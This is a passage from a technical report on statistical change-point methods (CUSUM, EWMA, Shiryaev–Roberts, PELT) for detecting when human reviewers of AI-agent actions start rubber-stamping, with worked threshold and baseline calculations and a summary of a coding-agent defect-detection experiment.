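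If the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the typical time doesn't change, the slope chart gains an average of 0.18 on the log-likelihood scale. This is about a third of what the time chart gains from a 40% speed-up.

Centring *x* keeps a uniform speed-up from looking like a change in slope. If R7 becomes one standard deviation faster on every edit, long edits raise the slope chart and short ones lower it by the same amount. These effects cancel only while the mix of edits stays the same. If the average edit grows from 40 lines to 66, *x* averages 0.5 instead of zero, and the uniform speed-up alone makes the slope chart drift upwards by about 0.1 per review. So when both charts raise an alarm after a change in the queue, the analyst should refit the regression to recent reviews before concluding that the slope has fallen.

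The product *xz* is what statisticians call a score, which measures how quickly the likelihood would change if the slope moved slightly away from its baseline. Before a change, scores average zero. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) uses scores to build a general CUSUM that checks whether a medical algorithm's predicted risks still match patients' outcomes. This chart adds up the scores from every possible starting date and takes the largest total in either direction. Unlike the slope chart above, it subtracts no allowance and its limit changes over time.

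Two parts of their method would suit review logs. It scores each new observation against a baseline estimated only from earlier observations, so an unusual result can't shift its own baseline and look more normal. It also recalculates the limit as the data come in, by simulating what the model would produce for the observed cases if nothing had changed. In a review log, the simulation would use the actual sizes of the edits, so a run of long edits would change the limit as well as the sum. But the analyst must choose in advance a monitoring period and the total chance of a false alarm during it, which was 10% in most of their simulations. Nobody appears to have tried the method on human reviewers.

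### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page found his chart by intuition, and for years no one knew whether another rule could do better. The answer depends on how one measures delay. *Quickest Change-Point Detection (2013)* points out that no rule can give the shortest average delay for every possible date of change. Gary Lorden therefore judged each rule by its longest average delay across all dates of change and all sequences of reviews before the change. For a CUSUM, the average delay is longest when the change begins with the sum at zero.

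Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. Among rules with the same false-alarm run length, its worst-case delay gets proportionally closer to the best possible as that run length grows. Both approach

$$\frac{\ln(\text{ARL}_0)}{I}$$

where *I* is the average evidence per review after the change, 0.5 for the time chart and 0.025 for the override chart.

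This limit is only a rough guide at the run lengths a team would use. For one false alarm every 930 reviews, it gives a delay of about 14 reviews for the time chart, but the actual delay is about ten. It is more useful for estimating how much the delay grows as false alarms become less frequent. Making them ten times rarer adds about five reviews to the time chart's delay and about 93 to the override chart's.

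Lorden treated the CUSUM as a collection of tests. A new test starts at every review, and the chart raises an alarm when any test reaches the threshold. Lorden showed that if each test has at most a probability α of ever giving a false alarm, the collection will run for an average of at least 1/α reviews before giving one. A threshold of 5 gives an α of e^−5, or one in 148, so the false-alarm run length must be at least 148. The actual value is 930, well above this lower bound.

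Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM's optimality does not depend on long run lengths. If the threshold gives exactly the required false-alarm run length, no other rule with a run length at least as long has a shorter worst-case delay. Xie and colleagues note that this exact result applies to a slightly modified CUSUM, and they call Lorden's measure pessimistic because it is based on the least helpful history before the change. The CUSUM is still asymptotically optimal under Moshe Pollak's milder measure, which averages over the histories that had not already caused an alarm.

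### What a review log does to the proof

The theorems assume that the analyst knows the distribution of residuals both before and after the change. A team actually estimates R7's baseline from past reviews, and it chooses δ because a 40% fall seems worth detecting, not because it knows R7 will speed up by that amount. If the real fall is 60%, the chart still works, but a chart designed for 60% would detect it sooner. When the baseline is uncertain, Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, suggests reversing the usual approach by fixing how quickly the rule must detect one particular change, then making false alarms as rare as possible. That may suit a team that knows which kind of lapse would be dangerous but is less sure what normal reviewing looks like.

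The CUSUM also assumes that reviews are independent, which they rarely are. R7 may be tired all afternoon or spend an hour on edits from the same easy task, so fast reviews come in clusters. Such a cluster can trigger an alarm even when there has been no lasting change. If the correlation between residuals is 0.3 for consecutive reviews and falls geometrically as reviews get further apart, the variance of a long sum is 86% larger than it would be with independent reviews.

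The remedy is to compare each review with the value predicted from the previous ones, an approach Xie and colleagues describe in general form. Here the analyst subtracts 0.3 times the previous residual from the current one and rescales the result. Under suitable conditions, the CUSUM is again asymptotically optimal. But correlated reviews contain less information. After a 40% fall, each review adds an average of 0.27 to the evidence instead of 0.5, so detection takes nearly twice as long.

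The theory also assumes that a change is sudden and permanent, but habituation may be neither. Suppose R7's log review time falls steadily, by one standard deviation over 200 reviews. For the first 100 reviews, the average residual is still smaller than the allowance, so the sum has no tendency to rise. Without random variation, the sum would then take about 45 more reviews to reach 5. Variation will usually trigger the alarm somewhat earlier, but the last zero, which is used to date the change, will still tend to fall near the middle of the decline rather than at its start. An analyst who checks only the actions R7 approved after that date will miss many that R7 reviewed with less than normal care.

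The CUSUM can still be a good choice, but a team can't cite the theorems as a guarantee. It should test the chart on real or simulated logs that contain the correlations and gradual declines the team expects.

### Other methods and what they are for

A CUSUM is one of several methods for finding a change in a sequence, and the right one depends on what the team wants to know. The table applies six of these methods to the residuals from R7's ten reviews.

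| Method | What it is for | Result for R7's ten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | Finding a single abnormal review | No alarm at three standard deviations |
| CUSUM | Detecting a lasting change of a chosen size | Alarm at review 10, change dated to after review 3 |
| EWMA | Showing how far recent reviews are from normal | Average of −1.09, past a limit of −1 at review 10 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Detecting a change that may come after a long wait | Statistic of 1,042, past a threshold of 930 at review 10 |
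| Bayesian online detection | Estimating the probability that a change has happened | 84% or 51%, depending on the prior |
| PELT | Dividing a finished log into periods | Best split after review 3, but too weak to count |

EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average. Each new value is a weighted average of the latest residual and the previous value:

$$Z(t) = \lambda z(t) + (1-\lambda)Z(t-1)$$

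With λ = 0.2, the latest review gets a weight of 20%, the one before 16%, and so on. The average is easier to explain to a manager than a CUSUM of 5.9, because a value of −1.09 means R7 has recently been taking about 42% less time than normal. The EWMA can also be useful to display alongside a CUSUM that raises the alarms, because it shows whether R7 has since returned to normal.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is a close relative of the CUSUM. Where the CUSUM uses only the most likely starting date, this procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. If ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio for one review, its formula is

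$$R(t) = \bigl(1+R(t-1)\bigr)e^{\ell(t)}$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure's average run length to a false alarm is at least as large as its threshold, so the threshold is easy to set. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a change in the distant future, while the CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's worst case. This would be a reason to prefer Shiryaev–Roberts for a reviewer who works carefully for a year before lapsing. *Beyond boundaries* reports that, by Pollak's milder measure, the delay of a version that starts from a random value approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. For R7's ten reviews, Shiryaev–Roberts and the CUSUM raise the alarm at the same point.

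Neither number is a probability. To get one, the analyst has to say in advance how often reviewers change, which statisticians call a prior. The simplest Bayesian method, due to Albert Shiryaev, assumes the same probability ρ of a change at each review. It divides each step of the formula above by 1 − ρ, and the probability that a change has already happened is then

$$p(t) = \frac{\rho R(t)}{1+\rho R(t)}$$

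After R7's tenth review, the probability that R7 has changed is 84% if the analyst expects a change about once in 200 reviews, but only 51% if the analyst expects one in 1,000. A manager deciding whether to act would most like to have a probability, but here it depends heavily on the expected frequency of changes, which few teams could estimate.

More elaborate Bayesian methods also continually estimate the size of the change. Feng and colleagues compared one with their score-based CUSUM and found that it needed much more computing and was sensitive to the prior. In their simulations, the CUSUM detected both large and small changes more often, although they were testing their own method. They also tested both methods on a model that predicted nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients, and both raised alarms in late 2020. The pandemic had changed which patients were having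 surgery, and the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, so a real change is plausible, but its true date is unknown.

All of these methods detect changes as the reviews arrive. PELT, short for pruned exact linear time, works on a log that is already complete. It finds the set of dates that best divides the log into periods with different averages, and adds a penalty for each extra date so that it doesn't split the log at every fluctuation. For R7's ten reviews, the best split is after the third, the same date the CUSUM gives. That split reduces the sum of squared residuals by 4.4, just less than a common penalty of 2 ln 10, or 4.6, so PELT would report no change. The CUSUM had an advantage because its baseline fixed R7's normal residual at zero, while PELT had to estimate it from the first three reviews.

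With a longer log, PELT can find several changes, including ones that have since reversed, so it suits an investigator who wants to know after an incident which months of approvals to re-examine. It too looks for sudden steps. If R7's review times had fallen gradually between March and June, PELT would probably report the decline as a series of steps whose dates had no particular meaning.

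## Choosing the threshold and the baseline

The threshold of 5 on R7's time chart is a common choice, but whether it suits a team depends on how many false alarms the team has time to investigate. The baseline needs as much care, since a small error in it can triple the rate of false alarms.

### How often a chart raises a false alarm

The false-alarm run length and the detection delay are both average run lengths (ARL), one without a change in the reviewer and one after it. A computer can calculate both exactly, but an approximation that the statistician David Siegmund published in 1985 needs only a pocket calculator. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give it as

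$$\text{ARL} = \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

where Δ is the average amount each review adds to the sum, ignoring the restarts at zero. For a reviewer who hasn't changed, Δ is −*k*. After a fall of δ standard deviations it is δ − *k*, and if that happens to be zero, the run length is *b*². The 1.166 is there because the sum moves in jumps and overshoots its limits instead of landing on them.

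With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, *b* is 6.166. The formula gives (e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 reviews between false alarms, and a delay of about ten reviews in detecting a fall of one standard deviation. The statistical software company SAS publishes a table of more exact values, which lists 931 and 10.4 for the same chart. The table is a useful check, but it seems to have a misprint at *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 6. It lists a one-sided run length of 350.80 there, but its two-sided figure implies 250.80, and Siegmund's formula gives 251.

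The average wait for a false alarm is 938 reviews, but many come much sooner. False alarms arrive almost at random, so about one chart in five will raise one within 200 reviews, and half will within 650.

### What the team has to investigate

R7 reviews about 200 actions a month, so R7's chart would raise a false alarm about every five months, which a manager could tolerate. A team of 20 people who each review 50 actions a day completes 1,000 reviews a day, so the same threshold would raise about one false alarm every working day.

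| Threshold (h) | Reviews between false alarms | False alarms for the team | Delay after a 40% fall in review time | Delay after a 22% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | Three a day | 8 reviews | 27 reviews |
| 5 | 938 | One a day | 10 reviews | 38 reviews |
| 6 | 2,570 | One every 2.6 days | 12 reviews | 51 reviews |
| 7 | 7,020 | One a week | 14 reviews | 67 reviews |
| 8 | 19,100 | One every 19 days | 16 reviews | 84 reviews |
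| 9.1 | About 60,000 | One every 60 days | 19 reviews | 106 reviews |

Days in the table are working days, and "one a week" means one false alarm every seven working days. A team that wants only one false alarm in 60 working days needs a threshold of about 9.1. Detecting a 40% fall in review time then takes 19 reviews instead of ten, but at 50 reviews a day both are less than half a day's work.

The higher threshold also makes alarms more believable. Suppose each of the 20 reviewers lapses once a year. Over 240 working days, a threshold of 5 would produce about 256 false alarms and 20 real ones, so 93% of investigations would find nothing. A manager who kept finding nothing would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them. A threshold of 9.1 would produce four false alarms a year, so five in six alarms would be real.

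The delay grows slowly because the sum tends to fall before a change and rise after it. While R7 reviews normally, the sum tends to fall by 0.5 per review, so only a chance run of fast reviews can carry it up to the threshold. Raising the threshold by one unit makes such a run about 2.7 times rarer. After a fall of one standard deviation, the sum climbs by 0.5 per review on average, so it needs only two more reviews to reach the higher threshold. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the general version, in which the run length grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows in proportion to it.

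This favorable trade-off applies only to changes larger than the allowance. A 22% fall in review time only cancels the allowance, so the sum then reaches the threshold only through random variation. Raising the threshold from 5 to 9.1 nearly triples the delay in detecting such a fall, from 38 reviews to 106.

### Running three charts for each reviewer

A team that charts review times, overrides and the complexity slope has three sources of false alarms. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay give the rule for combining charts that run side by side:

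$$\frac{1}{\text{ARL}} = \frac{1}{\text{ARL}_1} + \frac{1}{\text{ARL}_2}$$

They apply it to a pair of charts, one for rises and one for falls, but the same reasoning works for three. If each chart has a run length of 938, a reviewer's three charts together raise a false alarm about every 313 reviews, and the team of 20 gets about three false alarms a day. The team gets somewhat fewer when alarms coincide, as they may on the time and slope charts, which use the same residuals.

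To get back to one false alarm in 60 days, each chart needs a run length of 180,000. For the time chart, that means a threshold of about 10.2 and a delay of 21 reviews, only two more than before. The override chart's delay grows much more because each decision provides so little evidence. Its delay in detecting a fall in the override rate from 5% to 1% rises from about 110 reviews, at a run length of 950, to about 320 at 180,000.

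Dividing the permitted false alarms equally among the three charts is therefore wasteful. If the team gives the override chart 80% of them and the other two charts 10% each, the override chart's delay drops to about 290 reviews, while the time chart's rises only to 23.

Siegmund's formula assumes normally distributed residuals, so it doesn't apply to a chart of yes-or-no decisions. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, describe a method that works for such charts. They divide the range from zero to the threshold into about 250 steps and calculate the chance of moving from each step to every other at the next observation. They then solve a set of linear equations to get the average run length.

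### How much a wrong baseline costs

These figures assume that the analyst knows R7's normal review time exactly. In practice, the analyst estimates it, and an average of 50 reviews has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations. If R7 happened to be slower than usual by that much during those 50 reviews, the baseline is too high and R7's ordinary reviews look 0.14 standard deviations too fast. This changes Δ in Siegmund's formula from −0.5 to −0.36, which cuts the run length from 938 to about 300.

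| Reviews in the baseline | Standard error | Run length if the baseline is too slow by that much | Run length if it is too fast by that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 300 | 3,300 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 520 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 720 | 1,200 |

Even an error in the favorable direction slows detection. With the longest run length in the table, the chart needs about 13 reviews instead of ten to detect a 40% fall.

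The average of 300 and 3,300 is 1,800, nearly twice the intended 938, even though one of the two charts raises false alarms three times as often as intended. For this reason, *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) calls for separating the run length for one actual baseline from the average over all the baselines a team might have drawn. According to the review, estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases.

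Errors in the estimated spread also affect the run length. With 50 reviews, the standard error of the spread is about 10%. If the analyst underestimates the spread by that much, every residual looks 11% larger than it should, and the run length falls to about 390 even if the estimated mean is exactly right. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a much larger error in a realistic example from a textbook by Hawkins and Olwell, where estimating the variance put the true run length off by a factor of about 100.

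*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) simulated CUSUM charts with an intended run length of 100 and a mean and spread estimated from 50 observations. Only about half of the charts reached 100, and more than a fifth had a run length below 50.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold enough to allow for most unlucky baseline samples. The analyst draws a new sample of 50 from the 50 baseline reviews, allowing repeats, and refits the baseline to it. Treating the original sample as the truth, the analyst then calculates how far the threshold that looks right for the refitted baseline falls below the one it needs. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times and adds a margin large enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of cases. In the simulations, about 90% of the charts then had a run length of at least 100, and real changes took only slightly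 longer to detect.

A rough calculation for R7 accounts only for error in the baseline mean. In 90% of samples of 50, the mean would be at most 0.18 standard deviations too slow. If the baseline is off by that much, the threshold has to rise from 5 to about 7.1 to keep the run length at 938. If the baseline is in fact correct, the higher threshold means that a 40% fall takes 15 reviews to detect instead of ten.

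The method also works for a regression baseline, provided the analyst resamples whole rows so that each review time stays with its action. Gandy and Kvaløy found that resampling the data worked well when the observations weren't normally distributed, whereas simulating from an assumed normal distribution did not. A reviewer's times may be only roughly lognormal, so the analyst has good reason to resample the actual log.

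Another approach is the self-starting CUSUM, which needs no separate baseline period. It compares each review with an estimate from all the earlier ones and adjusts for how uncertain that estimate still is. According to *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019), this gives exactly the same average run length as a chart with a known baseline, though some researchers argue that the first few readings continue to influence it. A more practical objection is that if R7 starts rubber-stamping in the second week, those reviews soon make up most of the estimate.

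### Borrowing from colleagues, and the first weeks

When a reviewer has little history, colleagues' reviews can help to fill in the baseline. The least misleading way to do this is to borrow different amounts for different numbers. Suppose reviewers' usual log times for the same action vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one person's times vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.5. After *n* reviews, the best estimate of a person's level gives their own average a weight of

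$$w = \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.5^2/n}$$

and the team's average the rest. The personal weight is 78% after ten reviews and 95% after 50, so pooling the level matters only at the start. A slope takes more data to estimate, and a team may reasonably borrow for longer there.

Applying the team's level to everyone would be a mistake. The expert who reads as carefully as R7 but twice as fast has an average residual of −1.4 against R7's baseline. At a threshold of 5, the expert would set off an alarm after about six reviews, and again about six reviews after each restart of the chart.

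New reviewers get faster as they learn the code. Suppose a newcomer's review time falls by 10% each time their total number of reviews doubles. If the baseline covers their first 50 reviews, their review time will be about 0.7 standard deviations below it by the 200th, and the chart will flag learning as a lapse. If the baseline covers reviews 151 to 200 instead, the gap at the 400th review is only 0.25 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance.

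Adding experience to the regression to remove the learning effect could also hide habituation, which grows with experience too, as the gradual rise in approvals among GitHub reviewers suggests. A regression fitted to one person's history can't show how much of a fall in review time comes from skill and how much from boredom. Leaving out the first few weeks is cruder but safer, though it means that nobody is monitoring the newcomer during that time. A team should have someone else check a sample of those early approvals.

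### Adjusting for the mix of actions

The time chart already adjusts for the complexity of each action because it uses residuals from a regression. The plain override chart doesn't, and experience in surgery shows what can go wrong without this adjustment.

Steiner and colleagues studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. They used the first two years of data to estimate each patient's risk of death from age, blood pressure and other facts known before the operation. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then ran CUSUM charts on the next five years of data, with and without adjusting for this risk.

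The unadjusted chart raised an alarm about an experienced surgeon near the end of 1994. The adjustment removed the alarm, because the surgeon had been taking the harder cases. An unadjusted chart of the trainees' results signalled that they were unusually good, since only 2.5% of their patients died. But they had been getting the simple cases and handing over operations that went wrong, and their adjusted results were about as expected.

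The adjusted chart weights each outcome by how surprising it is. When the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient in the safest group adds 0.67 to the sum, while that of a very high-risk patient adds 0.26. The researchers set the threshold for one false alarm in about 9,600 patients, or roughly nine years of operations, and the chart then took 215 patients to detect a real doubling of the odds. A simpler chart that added up observed deaths minus expected deaths took 485. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, also report that the adjusted CUSUM performs much better than the running plot that many hospitals use.

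The same method also works for overrides. Suppose R7 normally overrides 20% of database changes and 1% of documentation edits, and the queue is 21% database changes and 79% documentation edits, which gives an override rate of 5%. If documentation edits grow to 95% of the queue, the rate falls to 2% even though R7 reviews the same way as before. The unadjusted override chart then drifts upwards and eventually raises an alarm.

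An adjusted chart designed to detect a fall in the odds of an override to a fifth of normal would add 0.17 to its sum for each approved database change and 0.008 for each approved documentation edit. A long series of approvals therefore means little if R7 was only approving documentation. It would take 29 approved database changes in a row to raise the sum from zero to 5, but more than 600 approved documentation edits.

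The adjustment must be based on facts the reviewer can't influence. The surgical risk score left out how technically difficult a patient's arteries were, because surgeons could exaggerate the difficulty and always appear to do better than predicted. A reviewer who rates each action's complexity could similarly mark everything as simple, which would lower the chart's expected review time. The number of changed lines is a poorer measure of complexity, but R7 can't lower it.

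### The reviewer who was never engaged

Suppose a new reviewer, R12, has approved every action in about five seconds since the first day. R12's baseline is then five seconds with a complexity slope of zero, so the residuals average zero for as long as R12 keeps reviewing this way, and they don't reveal the rubber-stamping. The override chart doesn't reveal it either, because R12's normal override rate is zero and can't fall. If the team also runs a chart for unusually slow reviews, it might flag R12 for starting to read the actions.

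Comparing R12 with their own baseline cannot reveal the problem at any threshold, so the team has to judge the baseline itself before accepting it. Five seconds for 100 lines is 72,000 lines an hour, hundreds of times the recommended speed for a code inspection. A flat slope is also suspicious when colleagues reviewing the same queue have slopes around 0.6. A test with seeded errors would be more convincing than either the speed or the slope.

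Comparing a reviewer with colleagues won't reveal rubber-stamping if the whole team has been doing it from the start. The surgical charts have a similar limitation. Steiner and colleagues used the centre's own results from 1992 and 1993 as the standard, so their charts can show a departure from those results but not whether the results were good.

### Slow decline and the rolling baseline

Suppose R7 speeds up gradually, by 0.01 standard deviations per review. With a fixed baseline and no random variation, the sum stays at zero for the first 50 reviews, and the next reviews add 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The sum reaches a threshold of 5 after about 80 reviews, when R7 is taking a third less time than normal, and a threshold of 9.1 after about 93.

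Many monitoring systems instead compare each new value with a recent average. If the baseline is the average of R7's last 50 reviews, it falls as R7's values fall. The middle of that window is about 26 reviews back, so the gap between R7's latest value and the baseline stays at about 0.26 standard deviations however far the decline goes. The sum has no upward trend because that gap is less than the allowance of 0.5.

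Random variation would still push the statistic over the threshold eventually. Siegmund's formula, which ignores the error in the rolling average, gives a wait of roughly 140 reviews with a threshold of 5 and 1,200 with a threshold of 9.1. At this rate of decline, R7's time on a 40-line edit would fall from 68 seconds to five in 520 reviews. With the 9.1 threshold, which suits a large team, R7 could well stop reading without triggering an alarm.

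Steiner and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier surgical chart that kept updating its standard of acceptable performance. They write that updating helps if the first estimate was poor but may hide small gradual changes. A better compromise for a review log is to keep the baseline fixed and replace it only on a recorded date, after someone has checked the quality of recent reviews. If a team must have a moving baseline, it can at least leave a gap between the baseline and the reviews being tested. Comparing R7 with the reviews from 201 to 250 places back would show a difference of 2.3 standard deviations once the decline had lasted 250 reviews.

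A smaller allowance also lets the chart detect slow decline sooner. With *k* = 0.25, a threshold of about 8.5 gives the same run length of 938. On the noise-free calculation, the chart detects the gradual decline after about 66 reviews instead of 80, and Siegmund's formula gives 31 reviews instead of 38 for a sudden 22% fall. But a sudden 40% fall takes 12 reviews to detect instead of 10.

A smaller allowance makes the chart more sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the baseline is 0.14 standard deviations too slow, the run length drops to about 210, compared with 300 for the original chart. A team with only 50 baseline reviews per person should probably keep *k* at 0.5, while one with several hundred can lower it. An analyst can compare such designs more exactly with Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024), a free package for the statistics program R. It calculates run lengths for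 both steady drifts and sudden shifts, assuming independent normal observations.

### Correlated reviews

Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) note in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* that many studies have found charts designed for independent data seriously misleading when the data are correlated. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, R7's chart would give a false alarm about every 100 reviews instead of every 938, according to Siegmund's formula adjusted for the larger variance of the sum. This adjustment is rough, but a threshold of 5 is clearly too low.

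By the same rough calculation, a threshold of about 9 would restore the run length of 938, and a 40% fall would then take about 17 reviews to detect. The alternative of subtracting part of the previous residual from each new one works as long as the correlation stays the same, but a reviewer who starts clearing the queue in bursts would change both the correlation and the average. Polunchenko and Raghavan found that a change is much harder to detect at some new values of the correlation than at others.

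Simulation avoids most of these assumptions. The analyst builds artificial logs by drawing whole days at random from R7's baseline period, which preserves any clustering within a day, then runs the chart on them and raises the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. If the target is one false alarm in 60,000 reviews, it takes about six million simulated reviews to produce 100 false alarms, which a laptop can run quickly. The greater weakness is that 200 reviews at R7's pace cover only 20 different days. If R7 had no bad week in that month, the artificial logs won't reflect one.

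### Time of day, new interfaces and new agents

Suppose R7 is normally 20% faster after four o'clock. That difference is 0.45 standard deviations, which nearly cancels the allowance, so the sum almost stops falling late every afternoon and a few quick reviews can push it over the threshold. The usual remedy is to add a covariate to the regression, an extra term that lets the expected time depend on the hour.

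But R7 may be faster after four because R7 is tired and skims. With the hour as a covariate, afternoon skimming would count as normal on the chart. A covariate for the type of file or the version of the agent is easier to defend, because it describes the work rather than the reviewer's state of mind. If a team adjusts for the hour, it should check how large the adjustment is. An afternoon effect of 20% may be harmless, but one of 60% would be a reason to investigate.

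Changes to the review software affect everyone at once. If a new screen cuts 15 seconds of scrolling from each review, R7's time on a 40-line edit falls from 68 seconds to 53, or half a standard deviation. With a threshold of 5, a drop of that size would trigger an alarm for each reviewer after an average of 38 reviews. The busy team would get many alarms within a couple of days. The saving is also a larger share of a short review than of a long one, so it makes the complexity slope steeper.

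The simple remedy is to set every sum to zero and collect new baselines, but the charts can't be used until there is enough new data. Collecting a baseline of 50 reviews takes one day in the busy team but a week for R7. Also, if a reviewer had already begun to lapse, the lapse becomes part of their new baseline and counts as normal.

A better remedy is to keep the personal baselines and estimate one common shift from the whole team. Fifty reviews from each of 20 people give that shift a standard error of 0.03 standard deviations, if they react to the change in similar ways. R7's earlier decline then still counts against R7. But the new screen may have led the whole team to skim, and the common shift would hide that, so someone should check a sample of approvals from before and after the change.

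The time chart needs the same treatment when the agent is updated, and every row of the log should record the agent's version. The override chart needs a restart, because the agent's error rate has probably changed and the old override rate no longer describes normal reviewing. Monthly updates make this difficult. If R7 takes a month to make the 200 decisions needed for a new baseline, the next update arrives as soon as the baseline is ready, and the override chart never runs.

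If an automated check starts approving more of the easy actions after an update, R7 can also be left with a harder queue. Feng and colleagues faced a similar problem with medical algorithms, whose predictions influence which patients get treated and therefore which outcomes can be monitored. They recommend tracking results conditional on the factors likely to shift, instead of an overall average. For a review log, that means comparing R7's review times on actions of the same size, type and risk before and after the update. This works only if those factors capture how the automated check chooses which actions to approve.

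### From raw log to tuned chart

1. Remove automatic approvals from the log. Mark batch approvals, and calculate active review time from focus and activity events with a stated idle cut-off.
2. Choose a complexity measure that the reviewer can't influence, and record the type of action, the agent's version and the version of the review software in every row.
3. Pick a baseline period that starts after the reviewer's first few weeks and contains no major change. Aim for at least 200 reviews.
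4. Check that the reviewer was engaged during that period. Compare reading speed and complexity slope with colleagues' figures and with inspection guidelines, and test with seeded errors if possible. If the reviewer fails, deal with that first, since a chart won't help.
5. Regress log review time on log complexity and the chosen covariates. Borrow the slope from the team if the reviewer's own estimate is too uncertain.
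6. Calculate the standardised residuals and plot them against date, hour and type of action. Fix any pattern that comes from the work or the software, and measure the correlation between consecutive reviews.
7. Cap residuals at −2.5 if a single stray click shouldn't be able to set off an alarm.
8. Decide on the smallest lasting change worth detecting and set *k* to half of it in standard deviations. For a 40% fall in review time, *k* is 0.5.
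9. Decide how many false alarms the team can investigate. Divide the team's total number of reviews in that period by the permitted number to get the run length, and lengthen it if each reviewer has several charts.
10. Use Siegmund's formula for a first value of *h* on the time chart. For 1,000 reviews a day and one false alarm in 60 days, start at 9.1. For the override chart, use the step-by-step calculation or simulation.
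11. Simulate long logs by resampling whole days from the baseline period, refitting the baseline each time to include its uncertainty. Raise *h* until at least 90% of the refitted charts reach the required run length.
12. Add artificial lapses to the simulated logs, including a sudden 40% fall, a slow decline and a mixture with 30% five-second approvals. If the delays are too long, accept more false alarms or collect a larger baseline.
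13. Freeze the baseline, *k* and *h*, and write down which events will trigger a restart or a common adjustment. Start every sum at zero, and record the date and reason whenever anyone changes a setting.

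## Whether log signals track real scrutiny

A tuned chart can show that R7 now reviews 40% faster than in March, but not whether R7 also catches fewer mistakes, whatever the threshold. That requires comparing the log with a separate record of which mistakes R7 caught.

The comparison also has to be between reviews by the same person. An alarm from a chart with R7's personal baseline is supposed to mean that R7 misses more mistakes when R7 speeds up. Comparing the fast reviewers in a team with the slow ones wouldn't show this, because the fast ones may miss more mistakes only because they have less experience.

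No published study appears to have used a CUSUM on the logs of people reviewing AI agents, let alone compared its alarms with the mistakes reviewers missed. The GitHub studies by Yu and colleagues had no count of missed mistakes. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with a coding agent, research on people taking exams, and airport security.

### An experiment with a coding agent

After their interviews with AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function. Two of the functions were correct. Two had silent defects: they were wrong but passed the automated checks. The other two failed the checks and had a comment describing the problem. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the researchers warned them in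 the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. The silent defects were seeded errors, so the researchers knew whether each participant had fixed them.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% for a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 75% for one that ignored refunds. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

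Participants' confidence ratings were almost no help in telling missed defects from fixed ones. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

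| Signal | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Typing rate, deletions and cursor movement | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Heart and breathing measures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Average confidence, by round | 4.2 to 4.3 | 3.9 to 4.1 |

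Time was the strongest signal of whether a participant fixed the defect. In a model that allowed for repeated measurements of the same person, its odds ratio was 5.3 (95% interval 2.5 to 11.4), where 1 would mean no link. The odds ratio for eye fixations was 1.7, and its interval included 1. The fixation data also show why each person has to be compared with themselves. Across all tasks, fixations were less frequent when participants fixed the defect, but among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, fixations were more frequent when they fixed it.

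This is the best support so far for charting review times, but it is weaker than it looks because participants were timed until they handed in their work. Those who found a defect also spent time repairing it and testing the repair, so some of the extra five minutes was a result of finding the defect, not a reason they found it. Review logs have the same problem if overriding an action takes longer than approving it because the reviewer has to write an explanation.

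Raw review time was also a poor guide to performance across tasks. Participants spent the least time on the refund task, where they did best, and more than two minutes longer on the class-merging task, where they did worst. Adjusting for the number of changed lines would not have corrected for this, because line count doesn't measure how well a defect is hidden.

Repairs explain the typing result less well, because repairing code usually involves typing, although participants could also ask the agent for a fix and wait. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people were reading or thinking during the pauses, which would be another reason to avoid a short idle cut-off.

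The paper concludes that its findings "do not establish reliable real-time detection". Because participants differed so much, it recommends fitting a model to each person rather than using the same thresholds for everyone. The experiment lasted only one session, so it couldn't test whether months of approvals dull someone's attention. Participants also wrote prompts and edited code, so they had far more to do than a reviewer who can only approve or reject.

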